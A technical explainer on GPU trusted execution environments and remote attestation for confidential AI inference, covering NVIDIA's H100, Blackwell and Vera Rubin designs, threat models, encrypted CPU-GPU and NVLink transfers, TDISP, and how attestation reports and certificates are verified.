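# GPU trusted execution environments and remote attestation for AI inference: how they work, what they cost and whom they require you to trust

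## What a GPU trusted execution environment is meant to guarantee

A graphics processing unit (GPU) is the chip on which most large AI models run. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a region of a computer whose code and data the machine's operator should be unable to read or change, because the hardware enforces the boundary. A GPU inside a TEE would let a user send a confidential question to a model on someone else's computer and get an answer without the operator learning either. Engineers call the wider field confidential computing. Users check the environment through remote attestation, in which the hardware signs a statement of what it is running and the user examines that statement before sending anything.

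GPU trusted execution environments are needed because common encryption techniques do not protect data in use. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2023) treats this as a third state, after data at rest on a disk and data in transit over a network, which those techniques do cover. To answer a prompt, a GPU multiplies numbers derived from it by the model's weights, the billions of numbers that the model learned in training. With ordinary ciphers, it can do this only after decrypting both. According to Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, the host operating system, the hypervisor (the program that divides one physical machine among several virtual ones) and anyone with privileged access can then read the prompt in memory.

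The usual remedy is a contract, such as the "zero data retention" terms under which OpenAI, Anthropic and Fireworks AI promise to keep nothing. Kang (2026), in *Formally Verified ZDR AI Inference*, objects that these terms state a policy but give users no evidence that the software enforces it. In November 2026 the security company Dragos reported evidence of privacy failures at several inference providers, including on requests marked for zero retention, and OpenRouter, which routes requests to many providers, removed 125 endpoints from its zero-retention list. A TEE would not necessarily have helped those customers, because if the leaking program was the one the provider meant to run, it would still have leaked inside a TEE.

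Whom a GPU TEE must keep out depends on where the model runs. NVIDIA's reference architecture for companies that sell models describes a conflict between developers, who protect their weights by serving them only through cloud interfaces, and business customers, who want to process their data on machines they control. GPU TEEs are meant to protect the customer's data when the model runs on the developer's servers, and to protect the developer's weights from the customer's administrators when it runs on the customer's machines.

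### The parts and their names

The consortium's definition of confidential computing requires a TEE that is both hardware-based and attested. Microsoft's *What is confidential computing?* lists data confidentiality, data integrity and code integrity as the assurances such an environment should provide, meaning that outsiders cannot read the data, change it or replace the program that processes it. The list does not cover whether the machine will keep running or whether the program is well made.

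NVIDIA's H100, the first GPU to offer a trusted execution environment, cannot provide all these guarantees alone. It depends on a confidential VM, a virtual machine whose memory the CPU encrypts and isolates from the host using Intel's TDX or AMD's SEV-SNP. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs the H100's largely undocumented design by instrumenting NVIDIA's drivers and intercepting their traffic. It reports that the CPU gives each confidential VM its own temporary key, and that an engine in the memory controller encrypts data sent to that VM's private memory. The user's program and NVIDIA's driver run inside the VM, and the driver sets up a protected connection to the GPU.

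On the GPU, a setting called confidential mode (CC mode, in NVIDIA's terms) turns on isolation, encrypted links and attestation. *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA H100 GPUs for Secure and Trustworthy AI* (NVIDIA, 2023) describes three options for this setting. CC-Off is ordinary operation, and CC-On activates every protection. CC-DevTools follows the same workflow as CC-On but disables the protections so that developers can profile their code. A program can therefore run in much the same way with or without protection, so a user needs evidence from the hardware to know whether the protections are on.

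That evidence consists of measurements, which are cryptographic hashes of firmware, software or configuration. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes completely if even one bit of the input changes. The system measures each piece before running it, and the chip signs the measurements with a private key. Trust in that key, and every later check, depends on the root of trust, which is the key and first code that the manufacturer fixes in the chip. A verifier, which can be a program inside the confidential VM or a remote service, checks the signature, checks that the chip's certificates have not been revoked, and compares the measurements with reference values, the hashes that vendors publish for approved versions.

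No one should release a secret until attestation succeeds. In the container system NVIDIA describes, the model arrives encrypted, and a key broker service sends the decryption key into protected memory only after this check. According to NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down*, the handshake typically happens once, at startup, and adds no latency to individual requests.

### How a language model answers a request

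Confidential mode also adds overhead during operation, and the amount depends on what the GPU is doing. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words, in two phases. In prefill, it processes the whole prompt at once, doing a large amount of arithmetic in parallel, and produces the first output token. In decode, it generates the remaining tokens one at a time, each requiring another pass through the model's layers.

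The server keeps intermediate results for each token, called keys and values, in a store in GPU memory called the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to reprocess the entire text at every step. Llama-3 8B, a small open model, has 32 layers, and each layer stores 8 key vectors and 8 value vectors of 128 numbers per token. At two bytes per number, one token takes 2 × 32 × 8 × 128 × 2 = 131,072 bytes, or 128 KiB, so a text of 8,192 tokens fills 1 GiB. When many long conversations take up too much GPU memory, the server can move parts of the cache to the CPU's memory and fetch them back later. This data crosses the protected link between the two chips, and Yin and Wang (2026) found that confidential mode can more than double the delay in restoring a cache.

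Servers rarely handle one request at a time. Batch size is the number of requests that the GPU advances together. Because one reading of the weights serves the whole batch, larger batches raise throughput, the total number of tokens per second, though each user may wait a little longer for each token. What a single user notices is latency. NVIDIA's benchmarks divide it into time to first token, from submitting the request to the first token of the reply, and time per output token, the delay per token once the reply is streaming. For a reply of *n* tokens:

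total time ≈ time to first token + (*n* − 1) × time per output token

Suppose the first token takes half a second and each later one takes 20 milliseconds, so a 500-token reply takes about 10.5 seconds. If encryption adds 2 milliseconds to every decode step, the reply takes about one second longer. A 2-millisecond delay in prefill alone would be too short for the user to notice.

Large models do not fit on one GPU. NVIDIA's 2026 benchmark used Qwen3.5-397B, which has 397 billion weights, stored at one byte each. The weights take up about 397 GB before any KV cache, while an H100 has 80 GB of memory. Operators split such a model over several GPUs, for instance by giving each GPU a slice of every layer. The GPUs then exchange partial results at each layer over NVLink, NVIDIA's direct link between GPUs. Because these results derive from the prompt, a TEE for a large model has to cover the links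 between GPUs as well as the chips.

### Which attackers are in scope

Gu and colleagues describe NVIDIA's threat model, which lists the attacks the design should withstand and those it need not. It builds on the threat models of Intel TDX and AMD SEV. The attacker has physical or remote access to the host, may control its boot firmware, operating system, hypervisor and peripheral devices, and may read its memory. The attacker can also watch and alter the traffic between CPU and GPU, install different firmware on the GPU, reassign it from one confidential VM to another, or remove it from its slot. This description covers both a curious administrator at a cloud company and an intruder who has taken over the administrator's account.

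A GPU trusted execution environment is designed to protect confidentiality and integrity, but not availability. It cannot prevent denial of service, since whoever controls the host can stop the machine at any time. Gu and colleagues also place sophisticated physical attacks out of scope, such as opening the chip's package to probe the connections inside.

NVIDIA's 2023 post, by contrast, lists "physical attacks" among the threats in scope, without qualification. The two accounts are closer than they look, because the same post explains that data in the GPU's own memory is unencrypted, since NVIDIA considers that memory secure against "everyday physical attack tools". The design is meant to resist an attacker who taps the bus between CPU and GPU, but it assumes that nobody will take the GPU itself apart. *Graviton* (Volos, Vaswani and Bruno, 2018) made the same assumption before NVIDIA's product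 existed, arguing that memory inside the GPU package connects to the cores through a silicon layer that is extremely hard to snoop on, whereas CPU memory is connected by copper traces that are easy to reach. It allowed one exception, for a dishonest assembler who inserts a malicious die between the GPU and its memory.

Protection against side channels, which leak secrets through signals such as timing and access patterns, is less settled. Volos and colleagues excluded them from their threat model. NVIDIA disables the H100's performance counters in CC-On mode so that attackers cannot use them as a side channel, but this does not rule out other side channels.

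Under this threat model, the user has to trust the CPU and GPU packages, the vendors' firmware, and everything inside the confidential VM. The VM holds the sensitive code and data before they reach the GPU and has full privileges to configure the GPU. Gu and colleagues point out that an attacker who compromises the VM therefore undermines the GPU's protection, even if the GPU itself is sound.

### From Graviton to commercial services

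Graviton changed the GPU's command processor, the unit that receives work from the driver, and left the cores and memory controller as they were. On existing GPUs the driver managed GPU memory directly, so an attacker who controlled the driver controlled the memory. Graviton required the driver to send each allocation request through the command processor, which tracked the owner of every resource and blocked access by anyone else. No such chip existed, so the researchers emulated the new functions on ordinary NVIDIA cards. They measured overheads of 17 to 33%, mostly from encrypting and decrypting traffic to and from the GPU.

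A year later, *Heterogeneous Isolated Execution for Commodity GPUs* (Jang, Tang and colleagues, 2019) presented HIX, which relied on changes to the connection between CPU and GPU. Gu and colleagues judged that it gave no protection against hardware attacks on that connection or on GPU memory. Other groups tried to avoid new hardware altogether, for example by analyzing GPU programs before loading them. The most direct approach was to change the GPU itself, which only a manufacturer could do.

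NVIDIA's H100 was the first commercial GPU to support confidential computing, and NVIDIA opened the feature for early access in 2023. The next generation, Blackwell, extended protection to as many as eight GPUs joined by encrypted NVLink, so it can protect models far too large for a single GPU. VentureBeat reported from the CES 2026 trade show that the generation after that includes the Vera Rubin NVL72, a rack that encrypts the links among its 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* describes the whole rack as a unified security domain.

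NVIDIA launched Confidential Bare Metal, an alternative to the confidential VM, on October 21, 2026, according to Sina's Chinese news report *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026). It lets model developers run sensitive workloads on dedicated servers in other companies' data centers and manage the software themselves. The published security analysis of NVIDIA's design, including Gu and colleagues' work, mostly concerns the older VM-based setup.

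Apple has run Private Cloud Compute, its system for AI requests too demanding for a phone, on its own chips since 2024. In June 2026 it extended the system to Google Cloud machines with NVIDIA GPUs and Intel TDX. NVIDIA announced that "no one, not even the system's builders," can look at users' data. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* is more guarded. Apple does not rely on confidential computing alone to stop attackers with privileged access outside the VM, partly because of side channels. It also keeps an append-only ledger of the Google hardware in the fleet and requires at least two roots of trust from independent vendors for components that could leak user data if compromised.

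The other service, Model Vault from the Canadian AI company Cohere, gives each customer a dedicated deployment of Cohere's models. In September 2026 Cohere added confidential inference at no extra charge, using a confidential VM on Intel or AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs in confidential mode. Manoj Govindassamy, who directs serving at the company, told Kerner that nobody, including Cohere, the cloud provider and the cluster's operator, can see customer data.

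### The claim as five premises

Statements like these compress an argument. A user who has received a valid attestation report, and who concludes that the operator cannot read or alter the prompt, the output or the weights, is relying on the following:

1. The chip is genuine and its signing key is secret.
2. The measured software is the software that the user expects.
3. That software does what its publisher promises.
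4. The report belongs to the machine that answers the user.
5. Nobody outside the TEE can read or alter the computation.

The conclusion depends on all the premises, and any one of them can fail while the others hold. Premise 1 is false if someone has extracted a key, because that person can then sign any list of measurements and the signature will pass. Attestation addresses premise 2 most directly, since a verifier can compare hashes mechanically, but the comparison is only as reliable as the reference values.

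Premise 3 is different because establishing it requires inspecting the program. A server that copies every prompt to a log still has a valid measurement, and the verifier will accept it if the publisher lists that hash as a reference value. Cohere plans to publish its serving software so that auditors can confirm that it does not log or export data, and Apple has committed to publishing its binaries. NVIDIA has opened some of its drivers, but most of the components behind confidential mode remain closed, so Gu and colleagues had to infer much of how it works from the outside.

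Premise 4 fails if an operator forwards a genuine report from a well-run machine while a different machine handles the prompt, so the report has to be tied to the connection. *OpenPcc* (2026), an open-source serving system for Intel TDX and the H100, therefore combines CPU and GPU attestation with a secure channel between client and server, and adds tamper-proof logs of the software. Commercial descriptions can be vague about this. Govindassamy said that every inference returns an attestation report, but Kerner could not establish whether verification happens on each request or only once, when the environment boots.

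The word "nobody" makes premise 5 too strong, because the designers exclude an attacker who opens the package. It is defensible to claim that no attacker limited to the powers in the threat model can read or alter the computation. The conclusion then has the same limit, so a user who faces a better-equipped attacker cannot draw it from the report.

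## How the hardware isolates the computation

What NVIDIA's hardware does between a reset and the first prompt determines whether an attacker can read or alter the computation. An H100 is "sealed" if four conditions hold at once. Only firmware signed by NVIDIA runs on the GPU's internal processors. The GPU and the driver in the confidential VM share secret keys that the host does not have. A firewall keeps the host out of the GPU's protected memory and away from most of its control registers. No part of the GPU can copy protected data to outside memory without encrypting it.

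Gu and colleagues traced this process on an H100 in a server with AMD processors, and used NVIDIA's patents and driver code to fill in the steps they could not observe.

### From reset to first use

A setting in a small memory chip attached to the GPU determines whether the GPU starts in confidential mode, and a host administrator can change that setting with ordinary tools. The change takes effect only after the next reset, which deletes all session keys and wipes the GPU's memory before anything else on the system bus can access it. Turning off confidential mode therefore does not expose the data that was in memory.

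After the reset, the GPU performs a secure boot, in which each stage checks the digital signature on the next stage's firmware before running it. Three small processors inside the GPU start in sequence. The Foundation Security Processor (FSP) starts first and launches the GPU System Processor (GSP), which initializes the GPU and manages its resources. The GSP then starts the Secure Processor (SEC2), which NVIDIA designed specifically for confidential computing. Some boards also carry a separate security controller made by Microchip. On those boards, both the controller and the FSP's boot ROM, which is code fixed in the silicon, check the FSP's firmware.

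The GSP's firmware ships in NVIDIA's driver package. The driver in the VM loads two firmware images into unprotected system memory and sends the FSP the address of the smaller one, along with its hashes, public keys and signatures. The FSP copies this image and verifies its signature. The smaller image then runs, copies the larger one into GPU memory and verifies it. The host can tamper with either image in system memory, but an altered image will fail verification. A valid signature shows that NVIDIA issued the firmware, but a measurement is needed to identify which version is running.

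SEC2's next steps are less certain. The evidence Gu and colleagues collected suggests that it marks off the protected part of GPU memory, puts the GPU into confidential mode and produces the attestation report. NVIDIA attributed the last two jobs to the FSP in a 2023 talk but to SEC2 in its patents. Gu and colleagues argue that the difference does not matter for security, since the user has to trust both processors anyway.

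The GPU and the VM agree on shared keys through the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), an industry standard for authenticating hardware components and setting up encrypted sessions between them. The driver in the VM starts the handshake, the GSP responds, and they derive a shared master secret. Because the host relays their messages, it could try to respond in the GPU's place. The VM guards against this by checking the GPU's certificate during attestation, which works only if the chip's private key stays secret.

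From the master secret, both sides derive 44 session keys:

| Part of the GPU | What the keys protect | Number of keys |
|---|---|---|
| GSP | Commands and replies (2), memory transfers (2), reports of memory faults (2) | 6 |
| SEC2 | Data and commands from applications (2), data and commands from drivers (2), commands to wipe memory (2) | 6 |
| Copy engines | Bulk transfers, with 8 engines × 2 directions × 2 privilege levels | 32 |

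Copy engines move data into and out of GPU memory. Each has separate keys for traffic to the GPU and traffic back to the CPU, and also for ordinary programs and the operating system's drivers. SEC2 can decrypt but not encrypt, so all six of its keys are for traffic to the GPU, and the signals it sends back to report finished work are unprotected.

The GPU does not start another SPDM session until a reset has wiped its data. Otherwise, the host could shut down the VM and negotiate new keys with a GPU that still holds the VM's data.

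The VM is responsible for the last step. A verifier checks the GPU's certificates and attestation report, and if they pass, the user can switch the GPU to a "ready" state with a single command. Programs run on the GPU only after this.

### The firewall around memory and registers

A computer's processor normally controls a GPU by reading and writing at certain memory addresses, which the hardware redirects to the device. Base address registers, or BARs, define these address ranges. The BAR0 range leads to the GPU's control registers, which hold its settings and status, and other ranges lead to its memory. In ordinary operation, a host administrator can use these ranges to inspect or change nearly anything on the GPU, including a customer's data.

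Confidential mode puts a firewall on this connection. The firewall blocks the host from the compute protected region, which takes up most of the GPU's memory and holds the weights, prompts and KV cache. A mechanism called the BAR0 decoupler hides most of the control registers from the host, leaving a limited set so that it can still manage the device.

NVIDIA has not published a list of the registers that stay visible, so Gu and colleagues looked for them. Simulating an attacker on the host, they read the whole 16 MB BAR0 space of an H100 in 4,194,304 reads of 4 bytes each. With confidential mode off, 7.94% of the reads (about 333,000) returned a nonzero value and 80.25% returned an error code. With confidential mode on, 1,042 reads still returned a nonzero value, while 99.78% returned zero and 0.19% returned an error code.

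The drop from roughly 333,000 readable fields to 1,042 is good evidence that the decoupler works, but it does not show that the remaining fields are harmless. Nobody outside NVIDIA knows what most of them do, and Gu and colleagues have asked the company to explain why it needs to expose them. The count may also be too low, because a visible register that contains zero looks the same as a hidden one. The program only read registers, so it did not test whether the host can still write to some of them or what effect that would have.

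The firewall controls access from outside, and other rules restrict the GPU's own units. Once a compute engine has accessed the protected region, the hardware blocks it from accessing memory anywhere else and raises a fault if it tries. A copy engine can move data out of the region, but it encrypts that data. A faulty or malicious GPU program therefore cannot simply write a user's prompt into memory that the host can read.

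Data inside the protected region is in plaintext, because the H100 blocks outside access to this memory but does not encrypt it. Reads therefore need no decryption, which is one reason computation inside the GPU runs at almost full speed.

Leaving the GPU's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) unencrypted is safe only if, as the threat model assumes, nobody probes the package that holds the memory and the processor. Gu and colleagues consider such an attack difficult and risky because probing the package's dense layers would probably destroy the chip. But anyone who gets past the firewall, or manages to probe the package while the GPU is running, can read the data, whereas someone who taps the CPU's memory modules gets ciphertext.

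The assumption also depends on the product. In *The Serialized Bridge*, Yin and Wang (2026) tested GPUs in confidential mode, including the RTX Pro 6000, a Blackwell card with GDDR7 memory. GDDR7 chips sit on the circuit board, outside the GPU's package, where an attacker can reach the wires far more easily. The packaging argument does not cover such a card, so its users need another reason to believe that its memory is safe.

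### The path of one prompt

Suppose a user sends a question to a server with one sealed H100. The text reaches the VM over an encrypted internet connection. The serving program decrypts it in the VM's private memory and converts it into token numbers. The token numbers then have to get to the GPU, but the GPU cannot read the VM's private memory, and the VM cannot write directly into the GPU's protected region.

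The VM and the GPU exchange data through the bounce buffer, an area of shared memory that both can access and that the host can also read. NVIDIA's software in the VM encrypts the token numbers with a copy engine's key and places the ciphertext in this buffer. The copy engine fetches it, checks that nobody has altered it, and decrypts it into the protected region. The model then runs. The copy engine encrypts each output token with the key for the return direction and writes it to the bounce buffer, and the software in the VM checks and decrypts it. The VM then encrypts the answer for the user.

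The system uses counters to stop the host from recording a valid message and sending it again later, which encryption alone would not prevent. The encryption method takes a key, the data and a number called an initialization vector, and produces ciphertext and a short authentication tag. Each channel keeps one such number for each direction and increases it after every message. If the host saves message 41 and replays it when the GPU's counter is at 57, the GPU computes the tag with 57, gets a mismatch and rejects the message. If the host drops a message instead, the two sides' counters no longer match and the next check fails. The host can therefore interrupt communication, which the threat model allows, but it cannot change the content without detection.

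The GPU's commands need as much protection as its data, because an attacker who could insert commands could change what the GPU computes. Normally the driver writes lists of commands into memory that the GPU reads. Gu and colleagues worked out what replaces this in the driver that moves memory pages between CPU and GPU. At startup, the driver sends SEC2 signed commands that create 16 launch channels inside the protected region. Each channel alternates between a fixed step, which decrypts the next command list from the bounce buffer into protected memory, and a step that runs the list. The GPU therefore executes these lists only from memory that the host cannot change.

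The evidence is weaker for the prompt itself. Inference servers and other programs reach the GPU through CUDA, NVIDIA's computing platform, and the relevant parts of CUDA are closed-source. Gu and colleagues identified six paths by which data crosses between the VM and the GPU, and they marked confidentiality and integrity as unknown only for the CUDA path. They intercepted calls to the encryption library and saw CUDA collect keys for SEC2 and the copy engines. They inferred from this how CUDA protects user data, GPU programs and launch commands.

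An experiment by Yin and Wang supports part of that inference. When they disabled the CPU's dedicated encryption instructions inside the VM, the transfer rate to and from the GPU fell from 40.4 to 5.5 GB per second, so the CPU must be encrypting the bulk data on this path. The experiment cannot show that CUDA encrypts everything it should. On the paths that Gu and colleagues could examine, some control information and timing remained visible to the host.

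When the driver frees GPU memory, it sends SEC2 signed commands to overwrite the old contents with zeros. SEC2 checks each command's signature before running it, so the host cannot substitute a command that leaves a previous prompt in place.

### Joining several GPUs

A model that runs on several GPUs needs a sealed region that includes the links between them. NVIDIA has changed its approach with each generation:

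| Design | Between CPU and GPU | Between GPUs | What a tenant receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, single GPU | Encryption through a bounce buffer | No link | One GPU |
| Hopper, Protected PCIe | Encryption through a bounce buffer | NVLink in plaintext | The whole machine |
| Blackwell | Encryption through a bounce buffer | Encrypted NVLink | 1, 2, 4 or 8 GPUs of a shared machine |
| Vera Rubin NVL72 | Encrypted direct link | Encrypted NVLink | Part of a protected domain of up to 72 GPUs |

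The first software releases for the H100 supported only one confidential GPU per VM. NVIDIA later added a mode called Protected PCIe, which encrypts traffic between the CPU and GPU over PCIe, the standard connection between a computer's processor and its devices. For speed, it doesn't encrypt traffic over NVLink or through the NVSwitch chips that connect the GPUs. The operator assigns all the GPUs and switches in a machine to a single tenant to keep other customers away from this plaintext.

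Protected PCIe protects a tenant from a neighbor on the same machine, but not from someone who can tap the links or the switches. Gu and colleagues include such an attacker in the threat model, since they treat the interface between GPUs as untrusted. A customer who uses Protected PCIe has to assume that nobody will probe the board that carries the GPUs, which is a much stronger assumption than that nobody will open a chip package. Protected PCIe also wastes hardware in small deployments, because a tenant who needs two GPUs still occupies a machine with eight.

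In principle, GPUs without encrypted links can exchange data safely if the sender encrypts it into the small unprotected part of its memory and the receiver copies and decrypts it. Each pair of GPUs needs its own keys, so an eight-GPU machine needs keys for 28 pairs, and the copying would repeat at every layer of the model. Blackwell avoids this by building the encryption into NVLink. According to a reply in the NVIDIA forum thread *How does Blackwell support high performace NVLink encryption?*, this hardware works at or near the full speed of the link. The feature arrived later than the chips. A user in the same thread first reported that NVLink did not appear in a confidential VM with eight GPUs, then later confirmed that eight-GPU B200 systems worked with version 590 of the driver.

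Because the switches now forward ciphertext, a tenant no longer has to trust them with unencrypted data, and several tenants can share them. On an eight-GPU B300, a later Blackwell model, Yin and Wang ran two confidential VMs side by side with two GPUs each. Each VM detected only its own GPUs. Data moved between the two GPUs of one VM at 510 GB per second, and the driver reported that NVLink encryption was active. Yin and Wang did not tap the link to confirm this, and a software fault on the host kept them from testing a model workload across all eight GPUs. Their setup also required trusting the operator with the host program that configures the switches, because no attestation report covers it.

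### What changes with Vera Rubin

Hopper and Blackwell GPUs depend on Intel or AMD CPUs for the confidential VM. NVIDIA's own Grace CPU, which it pairs with Blackwell GPUs in its large racks, has no confidential mode. Supermicro's *Secure AI* advertises both B300 servers and the GB300 NVL72 rack as combining NVIDIA's protections with Intel TDX or AMD SEV. That is possible on servers with Intel or AMD processors, but the GB300 rack uses Grace CPUs, which support neither.

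Vera, the successor to Grace, does have a confidential mode. NVIDIA said in a January 2026 briefing that this mode made a rack-sized TEE possible, according to CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72*. NVIDIA's technical description of the platform lists encryption on NVLink-C2C, which directly links the CPUs to the GPUs and to one another, and on NVLink between GPUs. Other devices connect over encrypted PCIe. Attestation is meant to cover the CPUs, GPUs and network cards, along with their firmware and drivers.

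Vera and its GPUs can also address their combined memory as one pool. Because the link itself encrypts data, software should not need to encrypt each transfer and stage it in a bounce buffer, although NVIDIA names the technologies without describing the path the data takes. The listed technologies protect links and devices but do not encrypt the GPU's own memory, so Rubin probably still depends on the assumption that nobody can tap the inside of the package.

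A larger sealed region also requires trusting more parts, including the switches that connect the GPUs. The abstract of an NVIDIA talk at CC Summit (2026) described the challenge of attesting dozens of GPUs, CPUs and switches "as a unified trusted system". NVIDIA reported in 2026 that Vera Rubin was ramping up to full production, but what is known about its isolation comes from NVIDIA. Nobody has yet published a reconstruction comparable to Gu and colleagues' work on the H100.

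### TDISP and the end of the bounce buffer

The bounce buffer is needed because devices are untrusted by default, so the CPU blocks them from reading a confidential VM's private memory. The TEE Device Interface Security Protocol (TDISP), part of the PCIe standard, lets the VM grant access to a device it has checked.

Two trusted components manage the process: the TEE security manager on the CPU's side and the device security manager inside the GPU or other device. The host assigns the device to a VM, and the TEE security manager uses SPDM to verify the device's identity and measurements. It passes the evidence to the VM, which decides whether to accept the device. If the VM accepts, the CPU's memory-management hardware lets the device read and write the VM's private memory directly. Hardware encrypts the traffic on the PCIe link, and a marker on each packet distinguishes trusted traffic from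 the rest.

This would remove the software encryption that slows transfers today. Gu and colleagues also see a security benefit. With a bounce buffer, NVIDIA's programmers have to decide whether to encrypt each kind of data, and they can overlook something. An encrypted link covers everything that crosses it. But the VM has to trust the GPU more. Today a compromised GPU can see only what the VM sends it, but a device admitted through TDISP can fetch data from private memory on its own.

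Intel's version of this trusted input and output is called TDX Connect, and AMD's is SEV-TIO. Supermicro markets its Blackwell systems as having the first GPUs capable of it. But Gu and colleagues report that, according to the release notes for NVIDIA's driver 590, both Hopper and Blackwell still supported only encrypted transfers through bounce buffers. Yin and Wang found the same on a B300 with driver 595.

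Linux, which most of these servers run, is adding TDISP in stages. Williams (2025), in the pull request *PCIe Link Encryption and Device Authentication*, submitted the common foundation and the AMD implementation, one of three for different vendors. Both became part of Linux 6.19 in February 2026. Kernel Newbies' *Linux 6.19 was released on Sunday, 8 February 2026* (2026) explains that PCIe link encryption keeps the host's operating system from snooping on a device's traffic. That describes the finished design better than version 6.19, because encrypting the link stops someone who taps the wire, but as long as the data lands in shared memory, the host can read whatever software has not encrypted separately.

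In the missing stage, as Williams describes it, the VM validates the device's configuration and moves the device into a state called RUN. AMD's patches for this stage, *Implement SEV-TIO PCIe TDISP (phase2)*, went out for review in February 2026. Intel was a step behind. In March, Xu (2026) proposed only the link encryption in the patch series *PCIe Link Encryption Establishment via TDX platform services*, which developers were still discussing in July.

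The stable Linux kernel had reached version 7.3.7 by the end of November 2026, according to OpenNET's *Latest Linux kernel releases* (2026), and a current kernel may contain more of this work than 6.19 did. A prompt on a Blackwell GPU can skip the bounce buffer only if the CPU's firmware, the GPU's firmware and NVIDIA's driver also support TDISP.

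## What an attestation report contains and how it is checked

A remote user cannot observe the secure boot, the session keys or the firewall, so the user gets signed evidence about them in an attestation report from the GPU and a corresponding document from the CPU. Anyone with the public key that matches a chip's private key can confirm that nobody has altered what the chip signed. To confirm whose key it is, the verifier uses a certificate, which is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular device or organization. The key in one certificate can verify the signature on the next, which forms a chain back to a root certificate that the verifier already trusts.

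### The GPU's keys and certificates

NVIDIA burns a device identity key into fuses inside each GPU during manufacture. NVIDIA says that the chip never exposes this key to software, firmware or the host. Gu and colleagues report that only SEC2, the GPU's security processor, can access it.

The GPU signs attestation reports with the private half of a second key pair, the attestation key, rather than with its identity key. It derives this pair by mixing a fused secret with measurements of specific firmware, and the identity key signs a certificate for the public half. If that firmware changes, the GPU derives a different attestation key, so altered firmware cannot sign a report with the approved version's key. The certificate also contains an identifier for the firmware. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, which lists the results that NVIDIA's verifiers return, includes a check that this identifier matches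 the report.

A complete chain has five certificates. The attestation certificate authenticates the attestation key, and the device identity certificate authenticates the individual chip. The other three, in ascending order, are the provisioner certificate, which belongs to the NVIDIA authority that signs device identities, the model certificate and NVIDIA's root certificate. The GPU supplies the first two, and the driver in the VM supplies the other three. A compromised driver could supply a false root and a matching false chain, so the verifier discards the driver's root and uses its own copy of NVIDIA's root.

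A valid certificate chain shows that NVIDIA issued the chip's identity, but not that the chip's key is still secret. The verifier therefore checks each certificate with NVIDIA's revocation service, using the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), which returns "good", "revoked" or "unknown". In Intel's (2026) sample result for two Blackwell GPUs, the GPUs' certificates expire on December 31, 9999, while the certificates for the reference values expire in late 2027. A GPU's certificates effectively never lapse, so if someone extracts a chip's key, they stay good until NVIDIA finds out and revokes them.

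The revocation query also needs protection, because the host controls the VM's network connection and could replay an old "good" answer. To prevent this, the verifier can include a random number in the query that the signed answer must repeat. The sample command in NVIDIA's *API Documentation* omits this number and turns off verification of the answer. That is fine for a quick test, but a real verifier that used the same command would lose the protection.

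### The report and the reference values

Before asking for a report, the verifier generates a nonce, a random number that it uses only once. NVIDIA's tools require a 32-byte nonce. The GPU includes the nonce in the report before signing it, so an operator cannot save a report, tamper with the machine, and then present the saved report as new.

The report contains 64 measurement records, each with a measurement format code, a size and the hash of one component, such as a piece of firmware or a configuration setting. A separate block identifies the versions of the driver and the VBIOS, the startup firmware stored on the GPU's board. The verifier checks the signature with the public key in the attestation certificate, then uses the two version numbers to find the reference values.

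NVIDIA publishes reference values in files called Reference Integrity Manifests (RIMs), one for each version of the driver and one for each version of the VBIOS. Each file has its own signature and certificate chain. The verifier completes the chain with its own copy of the root and checks for revocation before using the hashes in the file. It then compiles the allowed values from the driver and VBIOS files and compares them with the records in the report. Verification fails if there is a single mismatch or if both files have an active value for the same record.

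The driver file's name is a little misleading, because the GPU cannot inspect NVIDIA's driver, which runs in the confidential VM. A developer asked on NVIDIA's forum what the file's values cover (*What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*). They probably cover the firmware that ships in the driver package and runs on the GPU.

Evidence about the driver must therefore come from the CPU's side. Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* recommends turning on Secure Boot in the VM, so that the VM loads only drivers that the Linux distribution has signed. Google treats the official driver as the root of trust for GPU attestation because it sets up the protected session with the GPU.

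With NVIDIA's current attestation toolkit, the user or the software that manages the VM must switch the GPU to the ready state after it passes attestation. This takes a separate command, so a carelessly written startup script could issue it without attesting the GPU at all. A remote user therefore cannot infer from a working GPU that anyone has verified it.

### What the CPU reports

On an Intel machine, software in the confidential VM first requests a report from the TDX module, Intel's code for isolating confidential VMs from the host. A small protected program on the same host, the quoting enclave, confirms that the report came from this machine and signs it with a key that Intel's certificates vouch for. Intel calls the signed report a quote. The quote contains several measurements of 48 bytes each, which IETF's *TDX EAT profile* (2024) lists by name:

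| Field | What it records |
|---|---|
| MRSEAM | The TDX module |
| MRTD | The initial contents of the VM, including its firmware |
| RTMR0 | The VM's virtual hardware and configuration |
| RTMR1 | The Linux kernel |
| RTMR2 | The kernel's parameters and initial file system |
| RTMR3 | Applications and other software that starts later |

The hardware fixes MRTD when the VM launches. The VM's own software adds measurements to the four runtime registers (RTMRs). The assignments in the table follow Phala, a company that sells confidential computing. enclaive's *Attestation Report* describes a setup that records the kernel's parameters and initial file system in RTMR1 instead. Reference values from one provider therefore may not match measurements from another's machines, even if both run the same kernel.

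A runtime register starts at zero, and each addition replaces its value according to this formula, in which ‖ means joining two strings of bytes:

new value = SHA-384(old value ‖ measurement)

If the VM records a program with hash *a* and then a model file with hash *b*, the register holds SHA-384(SHA-384(0 ‖ *a*) ‖ *b*). Software can add to the register but cannot set it to a chosen value, and nobody knows a practical way to find a later entry that cancels an earlier one. A malicious program therefore cannot erase the record of itself if the VM made that record before the program started. The VM also keeps a log of the entries, and the verifier recomputes the register value from the log and checks that it matches the signed value.

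Intel's *Infrastructure Setup* suggests four checks on a quote. The verifier confirms that the signature traces back to Intel, that the platform's firmware and TDX components are recent enough, and that the measurements match the expected values. It also examines the report data, a field that the VM fills with a value of its choice, such as a nonce or a hash of a public key.

The verifier needs data from Intel for these checks, including revocation lists and current security levels. Intel does not allow production systems to fetch this data for every check, so operators keep a cached copy, which expires after 30 days. If Intel revokes a CPU's certificate today, a verifier with a cached list could accept that CPU for several more weeks. NVIDIA's online revocation service has no such built-in delay.

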